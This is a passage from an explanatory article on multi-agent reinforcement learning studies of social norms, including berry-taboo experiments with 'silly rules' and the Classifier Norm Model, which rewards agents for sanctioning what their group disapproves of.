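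Because agents in a group influence one another, Köster and colleagues also tested them individually. They saved copies of every agent at 20 points in training and placed each copy in a small room containing only a berry or a marked agent. With learning switched off, they recorded how many steps the copy took to eat the berry or zap the agent, up to a limit of 30. They repeated each test 20 times.

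Agents from both taboo conditions learned to avoid the pink berry, but agents from the condition without rules did not. Those trained with the silly rule also avoided the harmless taboo berry. Nobody in the room could punish them, so they were evidently responding to the berry itself rather than to a possible punisher. The agents had never seen the room before, but they had seen the berries and the mark throughout training, so these tests don't show how agents would respond to a new taboo.

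### When a pointless rule helps

Agents with two taboos at first ate more forbidden berries than agents with one, as one would expect with twice as many in their world, and they punished each other more. Both behaviors later declined faster than in the groups with one taboo, and the groups with two eventually ate fewer forbidden berries in total. They also spent less time poisoned. In the single-object tests, they avoided the pink berry more and zapped the marked agent more readily.

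To see whether this raised the groups' earnings, Köster and colleagues divided training, which lasted a billion steps, into ten periods. In each period they compared the 15 populations with the silly rule with the 15 that had only the important rule. Three periods showed an advantage for the silly rule:

| Period | Steps, in millions | *t* (28 degrees of freedom) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 300–400 | 3.94 | 0.0005 |
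| Fifth | 400–500 | 3.26 | 0.003 |
| Sixth | 500–600 | 2.43 | 0.022 |

Making ten comparisons increases the likelihood of finding a difference by chance, so the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which here requires *p* to be below 0.005. The differences in the fourth and fifth periods meet this threshold, but the difference in the sixth does not. The differences are large, at about 1.4 standard deviations between populations in the fourth period and 1.2 in the fifth. Köster and colleagues also treated each population as one data point, which is the right choice because agents that learn together aren't independent. Their 2021 manuscript contains the same test results but numbers the periods differently, so the timing of the periods may be off by about 100 million steps.

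The advantage in total earnings did not last, although groups with the silly rule continued to suffer less poisoning. In the manuscript, Köster and colleagues suggest that maintaining a rule with no material use may have kept reducing earnings, and that agents might have been avoiding poison in clumsy ways, such as moving more slowly in general. They add that such losses weigh strongly against the usefulness of silly rules in the real world. A silly rule might therefore help a group of initially untrained agents that has only half a billion steps to train, but a group that trains for a billion steps gains little from still having one at the end.

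### One skill for every rule

Köster and colleagues' explanation of the result is that an agent can enforce every taboo with the same skill but has to learn to comply with each one separately. To enforce a taboo, it has to notice a marked agent, get close, aim the beam and fire, whichever berry the offender ate. To comply, it has to recognise the particular berry before eating it, and learning to avoid pink berries doesn't help it avoid any other colour.

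A second taboo, on a harmless berry, means more agents are marked, so every agent gets more practice at punishing. With practice, agents punish offenders sooner and miss fewer of them, which makes it easier for an offender's algorithm to connect the loss of 35 points with the berry that caused it. The group then learns to avoid the poisonous berry faster, even though much of its practice came from punishing agents that had eaten the harmless one.

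If this is right, populations that punish more in early training should suffer less poisoning later. Köster and colleagues compared punishment in the first 200 million steps with time spent poisoned in the next 200 million. The correlation was strong among populations with only the important rule (*r* = −0.79, *p* = 0.0004), but weaker and not statistically significant with the silly rule added (*r* = −0.39, *p* = 0.15). The 2021 manuscript reports *r* = −0.5 and *p* = 0.057 for the latter, and suggests that the second taboo left too little variation between populations for a strong correlation to appear. The single-object tests showed a similar pattern, with correlations of −0.86 for the important rule alone and −0.46 (*p* = 0.085) with the silly rule added.

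These correlations support the explanation only moderately. Some populations may learn everything faster than others, which would produce both more skilled punishment early and less poisoning later. Testing agents one at a time doesn't rule this out, because the agents still come from the same populations. The comparison between conditions is better evidence, since the researchers chose which populations got the extra taboo. It shows that the extra taboo helped, though it doesn't prove that practice was the reason.

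A condition with a taboo on a second poisonous berry could have tested this more directly. If agents benefit from practice, that taboo should work at least as well as one on a harmless berry, and making pink berries more common might too. The explanation doesn't require the extra rule to be pointless. In the manuscript, Köster and colleagues answer that important rules can be hard to add because a group first has to discover what is harmful, whereas it can create silly rules whenever it needs them.

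The difference between enforcing and complying is also partly a product of the game's design. Enforcement normally includes spotting the offence, but here both taboos lead to the same mark and the same bounty, so a punisher can recognize an offender without knowing which berry they ate. In a human group, someone who enforces a dress code has to tell a forbidden hat from a permitted one, which takes knowledge as specific to the rule as anything needed for compliance. Skill at chasing should still carry over from one rule to another, since, as Köster and colleagues point out, much of the work of punishing is directed at the offender and not at the offence.

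### Silly rules as a test of whether the group still punishes

The formal model of victims, bystanders and scofflaws by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion from different assumptions. Members already know the rules and how to punish, and are uncertain only about how many other members are punishers. Each member starts with an estimate and updates it by Bayes' rule after every encounter, based on whether its partner signalled a willingness to punish.

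Before every encounter, a member can quit the group and receive nothing from then on. A victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not, so ignoring the payoff lost to signaling, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. A member that quits also stops learning about the group, so it never gets a reason to return, even if it left because of a few unlucky encounters.

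Silly rules give members a safe way to find out. When a silly rule governs the encounter, the victim neither gains nor loses, but both members still see whether the other is a punisher. The model describes how common such encounters are by their density, *d*, the share of all encounters that a silly rule governs. They come on top of the important encounters and don't replace them. To ensure this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the discount factor γ with

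γ_d = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − γ),

which keeps the expected value of all future important encounters the same at any density. If γ is 0.99 and nine in ten encounters are silly, γ_d is 0.999. Members then have ten encounters in the time that they would otherwise have had one.

If signalling is free, more silly rules are always better for the members. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that as *d* approaches 1, a member's loss from not knowing the true share of punishers approaches zero. In their proof, a member stays for 1/√(1 − *d*) encounters and then decides whether to leave. At a density of 0.9999, it stays for 100 encounters, and the expected number of important ones among them is only 0.01. It can therefore estimate the share of punishers quite accurately while risking almost nothing.

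Signalling usually has some downside, so the researchers also ran simulations with 1,000 groups of 100 members in each setting. They varied the true share of punishers and members' initial confidence that 60 percent of the group would punish.

| True share of punishers | Members' confidence | Effect of a high density of silly rules |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | High | Groups shrink and collapse more often as signalling gets more expensive |
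| 60 percent | Low | More groups survive and they keep more members, if signalling is cheap |
| 40 percent | Low | Groups collapse sooner, if signalling is cheap |

In the last row, a faster collapse is good for the members, because they lose by staying in a group with too few punishers.

Confidence matters so much because it determines how far one encounter moves a member's estimate. A confident member's estimate has the weight of 50 past encounters, so meeting one non-punisher lowers it from 60 percent to just under 59. An unsure member's estimate has the weight of two, so the same encounter lowers it to 40 percent. In a group where 60 percent punish, the first partner is a non-punisher four times in ten. After ten encounters, only about 17 percent of unsure members would have an estimate below 50 percent. At a density of 0.9, an average of one in those ten encounters is important. In the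 simulations, about 75 percent of groups with this density survived 250 important encounters per member, with about 50 members on average. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules had lost most of their members before they stabilised.

The loss from signalling can cancel this benefit. If 60 percent of members punish, a victim gains 0.2 on average in an important encounter. Members are victims only half the time, so each gains 0.1 on average. When the density of silly rules is 0.9, a punisher signals ten times per important encounter. If it loses 0.02 per signal, it loses 0.2 in total and would do better to leave, but without silly rules it would lose only 0.02 and stay. This agrees with the simulations, in which groups with many silly rules collapsed rapidly at that loss per signal and groups with the fewest kept their size.

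Both models find that silly rules can help a group, but for different reasons. In the first, the rules give members information about each other, and in the berry game they give agents practice at punishing. The benefit is temporary in both models, because members become confident about each other and agents become skilled at punishing, but the drawbacks continue. In more recent work on language models, *Reading the Room* (2026) describes silly rules as essential to the stability of a group's norms, which is a stronger claim than either model supports. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether a newcomer can infer a hidden norm from what a community punishes.

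Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important only if obeying it benefits somebody else. By that definition, even the taboo on the poisonous berry is a silly rule, because the poison harms only the eater. The berry experiment is therefore evidence that punishment can teach agents to avoid a hidden danger to themselves. It's weaker evidence about rules against free-riding, where an agent gives something up by obeying.

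### What the environment supplies

Köster and colleagues say they haven't shown that punishment will evolve, because they gave their agents an "exogenously determined and hefty reward" for it. In the berry game, an agent that leaves punishment to others misses 15 points, nearly the value of four healthy berries. Since a hit removes the offender's mark, only the first agent to hit an offender gets the reward. Agents therefore have a reason to compete to punish first, and the second-order free-rider problem never arises.

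Köster and colleagues count the bounty as part of the group's income, so a correct zap lowers that income by only 20 points. They say the bounty could stand for an external payment or an inner drive to punish. If it stands for an inner drive, it arguably shouldn't count as income, and each correct zap would then lower the group's income by 55 points. Excluding the bounty would make a second taboo look worse at any stage of training where it led to more punishment.

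Köster and colleagues mention a proposal by the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd about where such a reward might come from in human groups. People may have a slight tendency to punish what others punish, and this may be enough to sustain the practice if the group also punishes those who don't take part. Köster and colleagues expect that their agents would also learn to punish inaction if the environment marked any agent that saw a violation and did nothing. They didn't run that experiment, and the environment would again have supplied both the mark and the reward. They also suggest that the reward may have begun with victims repaying those who helped them retaliate.

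The mark is as much a simplification as the bounty. It appears on every agent that has eaten a taboo berry and on no others, and all the other agents see it. Agents can still hit the wrong target, particularly early in training, but they never have to decide whether an act was a violation, and they cannot disagree about it. Because they depend entirely on the mark, anyone able to put it on an innocent agent could turn the whole group against that agent. Without the mark, an agent would have to infer from other agents' zaps which acts the group punishes, and it would need some other incentive to punish if there were no bounty.

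## How the Classifier Norm Model learns what the group disapproves of

In the berry game, the environment marked offenders and rewarded whoever zapped them. Agents built on the Classifier Norm Model (CNM) get neither kind of help from their environment. Each agent has to work out from the group's zaps which situations call for punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues also gave each agent an extra reward for zapping in those situations. They don't choose the norm in advance, so it can be about anything the agents happen to punish.

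### From zaps to a public record

The CNM learns in a Markov game with public sanctions, a term from Vinitsky and colleagues. This is an ordinary Markov game plus a running record of who could have punished whom and whether they did. Each entry in the record has four parts, (*i*, *j*, *c*, *z*).

A sanctioning opportunity (*i*, *j*) is a moment when agent *i* can punish agent *j*. In the two CNM games, agent *j* must be in range and agent *i*'s beam must be ready to fire, since there is a pause after each shot. The beam reaches three cells forward, in the agent's own column and the columns on either side. Opportunities in other settings need not depend on distance. For example, a customer can leave a restaurant a one-star review days after the meal.

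The context *c* is what agent *i* could see before it decided. The general definition lets *c* include agent *i*'s whole history of observations and actions, but in these games a single picture is enough because agents' colours show what work they have recently done.

The label *z* is 1 (disapproval) if agent *i* zaps agent *j* with its next action, and 0 (approval) if agent *i* does anything else. An agent that turns away, eats a berry or hasn't yet learned to use its beam is therefore recorded as approving. If an agent stays within range of an offender for ten steps and zaps it on the tenth, it produces nine approvals and one disapproval. Most entries are likely to be approvals even in a group that punishes readily. Vinitsky and colleagues mention the reverse definition, in which agents approve by rewarding each other, but they don't use it because most research on norms is about punishment.

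At every step, all agents receive the entries from the previous step. In a human community, this record would correspond to gossip. For self-driving cars, Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a database that every car can read from and write to.

### Training the classifier

Each agent trains its own classifier, a small neural network Ψ, on the record. The network takes the picture *c* and outputs the probability that an agent with this view would zap. Its input doesn't include the names *i* and *j*, or mark which agent is the target if several are in view. The network can only learn which features of a picture tend to go with a zap.

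Colour is easy for the classifier to learn. Its first layer processes the picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, the size of one cell in the game, so an agent's colour fills much of a block. The classifier couldn't learn a rule about the order in which agents do things, because a single picture doesn't show that order. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest training later versions on short stretches of video.

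The training minimises the binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit what happened:

*L* = −(1/*M*) × Σ [*z* log Ψ(*c*) + (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*))]

Here *M* is the number of opportunities. For an opportunity that ended in a zap, only the first term counts, so the loss is about 0.11 if the classifier gave the zap a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave 0.1. For an opportunity without a zap, the second term penalises high probabilities in the same way.

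Each agent has a private classifier, and agents share no networks. In the main experiments, however, all agents train their classifiers on the same record, so the classifiers should differ only through random starting values and random sampling. In Allelopathic Harvest, the sixteen agents' classifiers are nearly identical. The record also includes each agent's own zaps, so each agent learns partly from itself.

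Once agents stop doing something because others zap them for it, the record no longer contains examples of it. A neural network can forget what it learned about cases it no longer sees, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore freeze the classifier after a fixed number of steps. It still makes predictions but no longer learns from new events. The agents' policies continue to learn, so how they punish and comply can still change.

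### Paying agents to punish with the group

Before each decision, the agent's classifier assesses the previous frame and passes on a single digit, which is 1 if the probability of a zap is at least 0.5 and 0 if it is lower. This digit has two uses. It goes into the policy network as an extra input, alongside what that network has extracted from the current frame. It also determines the pseudo-reward, the payment that designers add inside the agent:

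| Agent's action | Classifier's output | Pseudo-reward |
|---|---|---|
| Zap | 0.5 or more | +α |
| Zap | Below 0.5 | −β |
| No zap | Any | 0 |

The policy learns to maximise the discounted sum of the pseudo-reward and the environment's reward. Vinitsky and colleagues block the learning signal from passing back through the digit, so training the policy can't directly adjust the classifier. Otherwise, it could change the classifier's predictions to suit the policy.

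The pseudo-reward removes the main obstacles that kept ordinary learners from enforcing norms. An agent receives it immediately, and it depends on the situation, so the agent doesn't earn it for removing just any rival.

The digit in the policy's input makes the agent's task easier still, because the same digit determines its pseudo-reward. The agent only has to learn to zap when the digit is 1 and somebody is in range. With β at twice α, as in the main CNM experiments, an agent that zapped indiscriminately would gain pseudo-reward only if its classifier supported more than two in three of its zaps.

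An agent that doesn't zap when its classifier predicts disapproval misses the reward α but isn't penalized, so the design omits the punishment of inaction that Köster and colleagues discussed.

Agents learn to comply from the environment's reward, because being zapped freezes them and can take away 10 points. The pseudo-reward doesn't directly teach compliance, because the classifier estimates whether an agent with a given view would zap another agent, not whether it is about to be zapped itself.

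Vinitsky and colleagues chose different settings for the two games:

| Setting | Allelopathic Harvest | Clean Up with Startup Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-reward for a supported zap (α) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Penalty for an unsupported zap (β) | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Other pairs of α and β tried | 0.4 and 0.8; 0.8 and 1.6 | 1.2 and 2.4 |
| Reward for food | Berry: 1 or 2 | Apple: 1 |
| Steps before the classifier freezes | 100 million | 50 million |

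(The main text of the preprint gives 50 million steps for Allelopathic Harvest as well, which conflicts with the appendix.)

In Clean Up with Startup Problem, a supported zap earns an agent as much reward as an apple. An unsupported zap, which goes against the classifier's prediction, loses it the equivalent of two apples, so the agent gains only if the zap brings it more than two extra apples. The penalty is weaker in Allelopathic Harvest, where any berry is worth more than the 0.4 an agent loses for an unsupported zap. The CNM still discourages agents from using the beam to compete for food in this game, but even one extra berry soon after the zap outweighs the penalty.

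The pseudo-reward of 0.2 is small next to the reward for a single berry, but large compared with what an agent gets from eating over time, because berries are scarce. In an evenly mixed field, about 0.1 berries ripen per step for all sixteen agents together, so an equal share yields each agent about 0.01 points per step. One supported zap therefore yields as much as about 20 steps of eating. If an agent's favourite colour covers the whole field, its share rises to about 0.04 points per step, and the zap still yields as much as about five steps. When an offender is in range, punishing it is usually the most rewarding thing an agent can do.

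Vinitsky and colleagues exclude the pseudo-reward when they measure how well a group does, because they regard it as an internal drive, but they count the points that agents lose from zaps. This is a stricter standard than in the berry game, where Köster and colleagues counted the bounty as income.

### A threshold set by the average

The appendix describes a step in the training that considerably changes what the classifier learns. In Allelopathic Harvest, each batch of data covers 100 steps and up to 1,600 opportunities. From these, the training procedure draws 32 that ended in a zap and 1,024 that did not. It averages the loss within each group and then adds the two averages:

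*L* = −[(1/32) × Σ log Ψ(*c*) over the zaps + (1/1024) × Σ log(1 − Ψ(*c*)) over the rest]

(The preprint omits the minus sign, evidently by mistake, since minimising the loss without it would make the predictions as bad as possible.) Each zap now counts 32 times as much as each opportunity without one. This trains the classifier as if half of all opportunities ended in a zap, however rare zaps are.

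To see the effect, let η be the probability of a zap in context *c*, and let π be the average probability over all opportunities. By Bayes' rule, context *c* is η/π times as common among the zaps as it is overall, and (1 − η)/(1 − π) times as common among the opportunities without a zap. The output that minimises the balanced loss is

Ψ(*c*) = (η/π) / [η/π + (1 − η)/(1 − π)].

This is at least 0.5 when η/π is at least (1 − η)/(1 − π), which simplifies to η ≥ π. **The classifier therefore flags a context when agents zap in it at least as often as they do on average.** With the ordinary loss, the best output would be η, and the classifier would flag a context only if agents zapped in it at least half the time.

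An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that half of all opportunities involve grey agents, the likely free-riders, and that other agents zap grey agents 8 percent of the time and coloured agents 3 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 opportunities, 55 end in a zap, so the average zap rate is 5.5 percent.

| | Grey target | Coloured target |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 500 | 500 |
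| Zaps | 40 | 15 |
| No zap | 460 | 485 |
| Output with the ordinary loss | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Output with the balanced loss | 0.60 | 0.35 |

A classifier trained with the ordinary loss flags nothing, so every zap brings the penalty β. Agents would learn to stop zapping altogether and lose their slight tendency to punish free-riders. The balanced classifier flags only grey agents. Agents then receive a reward of α for zapping grey agents and a penalty of β for zapping coloured ones, so they learn to zap grey agents more and coloured ones less. If they later zap grey targets 40 percent of the time and coloured ones 1 percent, the balanced classifier's outputs become 0.72 for grey and 0.04 for coloured.

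Vinitsky and colleagues call this amplification a bandwagon effect, but say they have no complete explanation of how their design selects and stabilises a norm. The balanced loss is probably part of the explanation, since with it a difference of five percentage points is enough to determine which zaps are rewarded.

The threshold follows from a more general result. *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* (Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2013) studies a measure now often called balanced accuracy. For the CNM, this is the average of the share of zaps that the classifier predicts and the share of opportunities without a zap for which it predicts none. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, balanced training approaches the best possible score on this measure as data accumulate. *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance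 Metrics* (Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues) derives the matching threshold, the average rate π, and credits Menon and colleagues with finding it first.

Vinitsky and colleagues also use balanced accuracy to evaluate their classifiers. To choose when to freeze the classifiers, they trained without a freeze and noted when the score passed 0.9. In the invented example, a classifier that flags every grey agent scores only 0.62, because it wrongly predicts a zap in the 460 cases where a grey agent was not zapped. If half the opportunities involved grey agents and the classifier used only colour, agents would have to zap grey targets nearly four times in five for the score to reach 0.9. So zaps probably followed a much clearer pattern by the time of the freeze than they do in the example.

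A threshold set by the average has some odd consequences. One is that a well-trained classifier always flags something, because the rates in all contexts can't be below their own average. A tolerant group that zaps once in a thousand opportunities still has contexts that its classifiers flag, and its members still earn α for zapping in them. Early in training, when agents fire at random, all contexts have about the same rate and the outputs are all close to 0.5. Chance then helps decide which contexts the classifier flags first. (An exact tie counts as support, so agents that zap everyone all the time could in principle continue to earn α for it.)

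Punishing one offence can also discourage punishment of another. For example, agents might zap grey targets 40 percent of the time, those that plant an unpopular colour 10 percent, and those that plant the popular colour 1 percent. If these groups make up 30, 20 and 50 percent of opportunities to zap, the average rate is 14.5 percent. Only grey agents exceed that average, so the classifier flags only them. Anyone who zaps a planter of the unpopular colour is penalised, even though the group zaps such planters ten times as often as planters of the popular colour. The group would then enforce planting but not agreement about which colour to plant.

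If free-riding then becomes rare, so that the shares are 5, 20 and 75 percent, the average falls to 4.75 percent and the classifier also starts to flag the unpopular colour. A group could deal with the free-rider problem first and the start-up problem later without anyone's attitude to either offence changing. This shift could go too far if the classifier never stopped learning, because it would still have to flag something after both offences had nearly disappeared.

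This describes an ideal classifier with plenty of data from a group whose behaviour is constant. The actual classifiers are small networks that learn from agents whose behaviour keeps changing, so they will match the formula only roughly.

### Why sanctions are public and rewards are not

Most methods that reliably get selfish learners to cooperate give them more information about each other than the CNM does. In one popular approach, a central process receives every agent's observations during training, and the agents act separately only after training. Other methods let agents inspect each other's policies or rewards. Hughes and colleagues' envious agents, for example, can observe each other's rewards.

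Vinitsky and colleagues offer three reasons not to make rewards public. A designer may want to change an agent's reward function without disturbing everyone else's agents. The function may be a trade secret, or the designer may have built it from users' private data. Finally, machines may share the road with human drivers, who can't publish their rewards but can honk to show disapproval.

Sanctions avoid these problems because they are already visible acts. People and machines could use the same channel, so a human driver's honk would be recorded in the same form as a self-driving car's. Vinitsky and colleagues add that a database of sanctions could help agents adapt to local customs, such as differences in driving between cities, and that agents could learn while in use, without a simulator. The freeze limits both benefits because the classifier then stops learning from new sanctions. A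 car that moved to another city would keep applying the first city's customs.

Every entry in the record also includes the picture that the potential punisher saw, even if it did nothing. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate this with a dashcam and microphone that upload every moment at which one driver could have honked at another. Companies would keep their reward functions and policies private, but they would have to publish much of what their cars record. Whether they would consider that less intrusive than sharing the reward functions and policies probably depends on the company and on the people in the pictures.

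Vinitsky and colleagues also tested a version in which agents learn only from sanctions they observe themselves, which gives them far fewer examples. With the public record, an agent can also learn without being punished itself. *NormGym* found that language models could sometimes correct their behaviour after sanctions against themselves, but had trouble learning from sanctions against others. A CNM classifier doesn't have this difficulty, because all entries in the record have the same form whoever was sanctioned.

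### Who decides what counts as a sanction

The record needs labels, which the model takes as given. Vinitsky and colleagues assume that all agents have common knowledge of which events are sanctions and whether each expresses approval or disapproval. Common knowledge usually means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The algorithm only needs the same labelling rule to apply to all agents, because no CNM agent reasons about what the others know.

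That rule still limits in advance what can count as disapproval. Agents can harm each other in many ways, and the definition of a sanction deliberately excludes most of them. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent can replant a neighbour's favourite berries in another colour or eat a berry that the neighbour was about to reach. Both acts harm the neighbour, but neither is recorded as disapproval. If agents started to replant berries in retaliation for free-riding, the classifiers would learn nothing from it.

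Vinitsky and colleagues defend the assumption with their comparison to the car horn. A honk is unpleasant mostly because drivers understand it as a rebuke, and someone who fears being misunderstood can add a rude gesture. Honking can also work when it is misread. A driver who mistakes a warning for a rebuke may still drive differently afterwards, and the effect on the group depends on how the overall pattern of honking changes people's driving.

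This is a good argument that sanctions can work without perfect agreement about each one, but a less convincing defence of the labels, because drivers had to learn what a horn means and CNM agents never have to learn what a sanction means. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines sanctions much more broadly, as sequences of symbols that encourage or discourage a change in behaviour. Under that definition, a newcomer to a human group would have to learn which words and looks express disapproval before learning what the group disapproves of. *NormGym* also leaves out this step, because it marks every agent that breaks the hidden norm with a red X.

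In a simulation with a single beam, the assumption causes few problems beyond mislabelling zaps aimed at food. It would matter more on real roads, where somebody would have to decide whether to include flashing headlights, tailgating or a long stare in the database.

### A motive built in by design

CNM agents punish with the group because their designers reward them for it. One could object that the model therefore assumes away the second-order free-rider problem. An agent that leaves punishment to others forgoes the reward α each time, just as an agent in the berry game missed the bounty.

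Vinitsky and colleagues state this assumption openly. They cite research on human punishment to support the idea that people are intrinsically motivated to disapprove of what their group disapproves of, and they give their agents the same motive. They study what such agents can achieve together and don't claim to explain where the motive comes from. The motive doesn't specify what to disapprove of, unlike the bounties in the earlier experiments, for which Dasgupta and Musolesi, like Köster and colleagues, chose the norm in advance. The CNM's pseudo-reward would support a rule against planting red as readily as one against planting green, so the model can still help explain how a group settles on one of them.

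Experiments with people offer some support for the motive. *Crowdsourcing punishment* (Son, Bhandari and FeldmanHall, 2019) reports five experiments with 399 participants in total. In the first, another player had $10 and kept between $6 and $9. The participant could accept the split, raise their own payout to match the other player's, or punish by swapping the two payouts. Before deciding, participants saw the choices of four other supposed victims, and the majority's choice took effect. Participants were more likely to punish when more of the four had chosen to, by up to 30 percentage points.

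In the second experiment, participants chose first and had seen only what earlier groups did. They still punished more after seeing more punitive groups, although the effect was weaker. This setup is closer to the CNM, whose agents also learn from a record of past punishment and then act alone.

The experiments don't show that people will give something up to punish with the group, because swapping the payouts cost participants nothing and gave them the largest payout. All of the offers were also obviously unfair, so participants followed others in deciding how to respond but didn't have to learn from them what counts as wrong, which is all the CNM classifier learns. Son and colleagues also found that the group influenced jurors, who had not been wronged themselves, less than it influenced victims. CNM agents mostly act as bystanders, so the weaker effect on jurors is more relevant to them.

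Evidence that people have some motive to conform doesn't justify making that motive as strong as the CNM does. Henrich and Boyd's proposal requires only a slight tendency to punish with the group, backed by punishment of those who don't take part. The CNM leaves out this backing and makes a single zap worth between about 5 and 20 steps of eating in Allelopathic Harvest.

Four of the six researchers behind the CNM later criticised this way of modelling norms. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) count it among the theories that depend on rewards chosen by the modeller. They argue that small changes in the ranking of these rewards can transform the results, and that modellers rarely have enough evidence to choose them. This criticism fits the CNM's settings fairly well. Vinitsky and colleagues chose them by trying a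 few pairs, and α is five times as large in one game as in the other. The ranking also differs between the games, since β is worth less than a berry in Allelopathic Harvest but more than an apple in the other game.

Leibo and colleagues propose a theory without rewards. In it, a person resembles a language model already trained on a culture, and acts by working out how someone like them would behave in the circumstances. The theory has no α or β to set. But the model gets its tendency to punish as others do from the cultural material it was trained on, so the theory doesn't explain the origin of that tendency either. Leibo and colleagues accept that their approach explains less about how culture first arose. The CNM begins with untrained agents, which makes it better suited to studying how a norm forms where there was none.

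The origin of the motive matters less to engineers, because they can build it in. But they would have to persuade every company to do the same. A car that never punishes others still benefits when other cars do, so each company would gain by leaving out the pseudo-reward. Since reward functions are private in this design, other companies could detect the omission only by noticing that the car rarely punishes others.

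## What groups of Classifier Norm Model agents did, and how stable their norms were

Vinitsky and colleagues built a motive to punish into every agent and observed which norms the groups formed. They ran the training 20 times in Allelopathic Harvest and 10 times in Clean Up with Startup Problem. For comparison, they trained groups of ordinary learners, which used the same algorithm without influence from the classifier.

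The CNM groups did better in both games. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour covered more than half of the field on average during the second half of an episode, and the agents earned more in total. In the other game, the groups let one type of pollution outweigh the other, so more apples grew. The extra food more than made up for the points that agents lost to zaps. (Vinitsky and colleagues show the gains as curves and state no figures for them in the text.)

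The classifiers soon predicted zaps well. Their balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5, passed 0.9 in the trial runs and stayed fairly high after the freeze. It settled faster when agents received the pseudo-reward than when the classifier had no effect on their rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute this to agents adjusting their behaviour to avoid punishment. The pseudo-reward should also raise accuracy directly, because it rewards agents for making the classifier's predictions come true. High accuracy therefore shows that a group punishes consistently, but not that the behaviour it targets is worth punishing.

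### How much a dominant colour is worth

Covering half the field with one colour is a smaller achievement than it sounds. Each berry ripens at a rate proportional to its colour's share, so the field's total output is proportional to the sum of the squared shares. If the other two colours split the rest of the field evenly, output compares with that of an even mix as follows:

| Share of the most common colour | Output relative to an even mix |
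|---|---|
| 33 percent | 1.0 |
| 50 percent | 1.1 |
| 70 percent | 1.6 |
| 90 percent | 2.4 |
| 100 percent | 3.0 |

If every group had stopped at just over half, the harvest would have grown by only about an eighth. But output rises faster as the share grows, so a few groups with nearly uniform fields can raise the average a lot. The runs did differ widely, which Vinitsky and colleagues attribute to the different colours that groups settled on.

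Training settings may also explain some of the variation. Each run used a randomly drawn learning rate and entropy bonus, each from a range whose highest value is ten times the lowest. The entropy bonus rewards agents for keeping their actions partly random. Some groups may therefore have done worse because they learned more slowly or fired more stray zaps, rather than because they had a worse norm.

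### The same number of zaps, on different targets

A group could also earn more by zapping less, since a second hit within the time limit takes away 10 points. Vinitsky and colleagues checked for this by counting zaps per episode. The total was about the same with and without the CNM in Allelopathic Harvest, and higher with the CNM in Clean Up with Startup Problem. They conclude that the gain must have come from a change in how agents used the beam.

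The rise in zapping in the second game isn't surprising, because a supported zap there brings as much reward as an apple. In Allelopathic Harvest, the total number of zaps stayed level. The pseudo-reward encourages some zaps and discourages others, and the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

The number of zaps doesn't fully determine how many points agents lose, because the loss also depends on how the hits are distributed. Ten hits take away no points if they land on ten different unmarked agents, but 50 if they land on five agents, twice each in quick succession. CNM agents might have lost fewer points by spreading their zaps more widely. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the fields also became less mixed and the pollution more lopsided, and both changes increase the food supply.

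A simpler model also suggests that who is punished can matter more than how much. In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (2025), punishers that became stricter where many neighbours cooperated protected the edges of cooperative areas and spread. Those that became stricter where few neighbours cooperated spent the same amount on punishment, but in areas full of defectors, and soon died out.

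### Two tests for a norm

A group can harvest more without having a norm, as happened in commons harvest when agents zapped each other over scarce apples. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore looked for two further signs of a norm: agents should keep planting in the same way as training continues, and those that deviate should be more likely to get zapped.

To check the planting, the paper plots each group's field as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for a field of one colour, and the centre stands for an even mix. A group stays at the centre if nobody plants, or if agents undo each other's work by turning red berries blue and blue berries red. CNM groups moved further towards the corners than groups of ordinary learners did, mostly within the first 100 million steps. Groups that reached a corner then changed little for hundreds of millions of steps.

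Every episode starts again with equal numbers of each colour, so a group can't stay at a corner just because the field was planted earlier. It has to replant much of the field each time. Most groups kept doing so, although a few shifted slightly and one fell back into complete free-riding.

For the second sign, Vinitsky and colleagues estimated how likely an agent of each colour was to get zapped. Counting victims isn't enough, because most victims may be red simply because most agents are. Bayes' rule corrects for this:

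*p*(zapped | colour) = *p*(colour | zapped) × *p*(zapped) / *p*(colour).

Take an invented group that mostly plants red:

| Agent's colour | Share of agents | Share of zapped agents | Risk relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 80 percent | 40 percent | 0.5 |
| Green | 10 percent | 20 percent | 2 |
| Grey | 10 percent | 40 percent | 4 |

In this example, a grey agent is eight times as likely to get zapped as a red one, and a green agent four times as likely, even though red agents are among the most frequent victims. Vinitsky and colleagues measured these gaps as differences between logarithms, about 2.1 and 1.4 here. They call the gaps "teaching signals" because a wide gap makes it easy for a learning algorithm to discover that planting the dominant colour reduces the risk of being zapped.

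They report that the CNM strengthened both signals. The gap between the two planted colours is the better evidence of a norm, since agents may also zap grey agents to compete for food. The attacker's motive makes no difference to the grey agent's learning, because an agent that is regularly zapped when it eats without planting has a reason to plant.

### Fields of blue berries

Some groups settled on blue, although no agent prefers it. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute this to chance events early in training. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue while punishing free-riders, the classifier learns to approve of planting blue. The agents' preferences probably do little to prevent this at that point, because replanting a single berry hardly changes how fast the field grows.

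Switching from an all-blue field to an all-red one would double the red camp's reward and leave the green camp's unchanged. The trouble is the way there, shown here in the units used earlier:

| Share of red in a field that is otherwise blue | Agents that favour red | Agents that favour green |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| One third | 2 | 1.7 |
| Two thirds | 3 | 1.7 |
| All | 6 | 3 |

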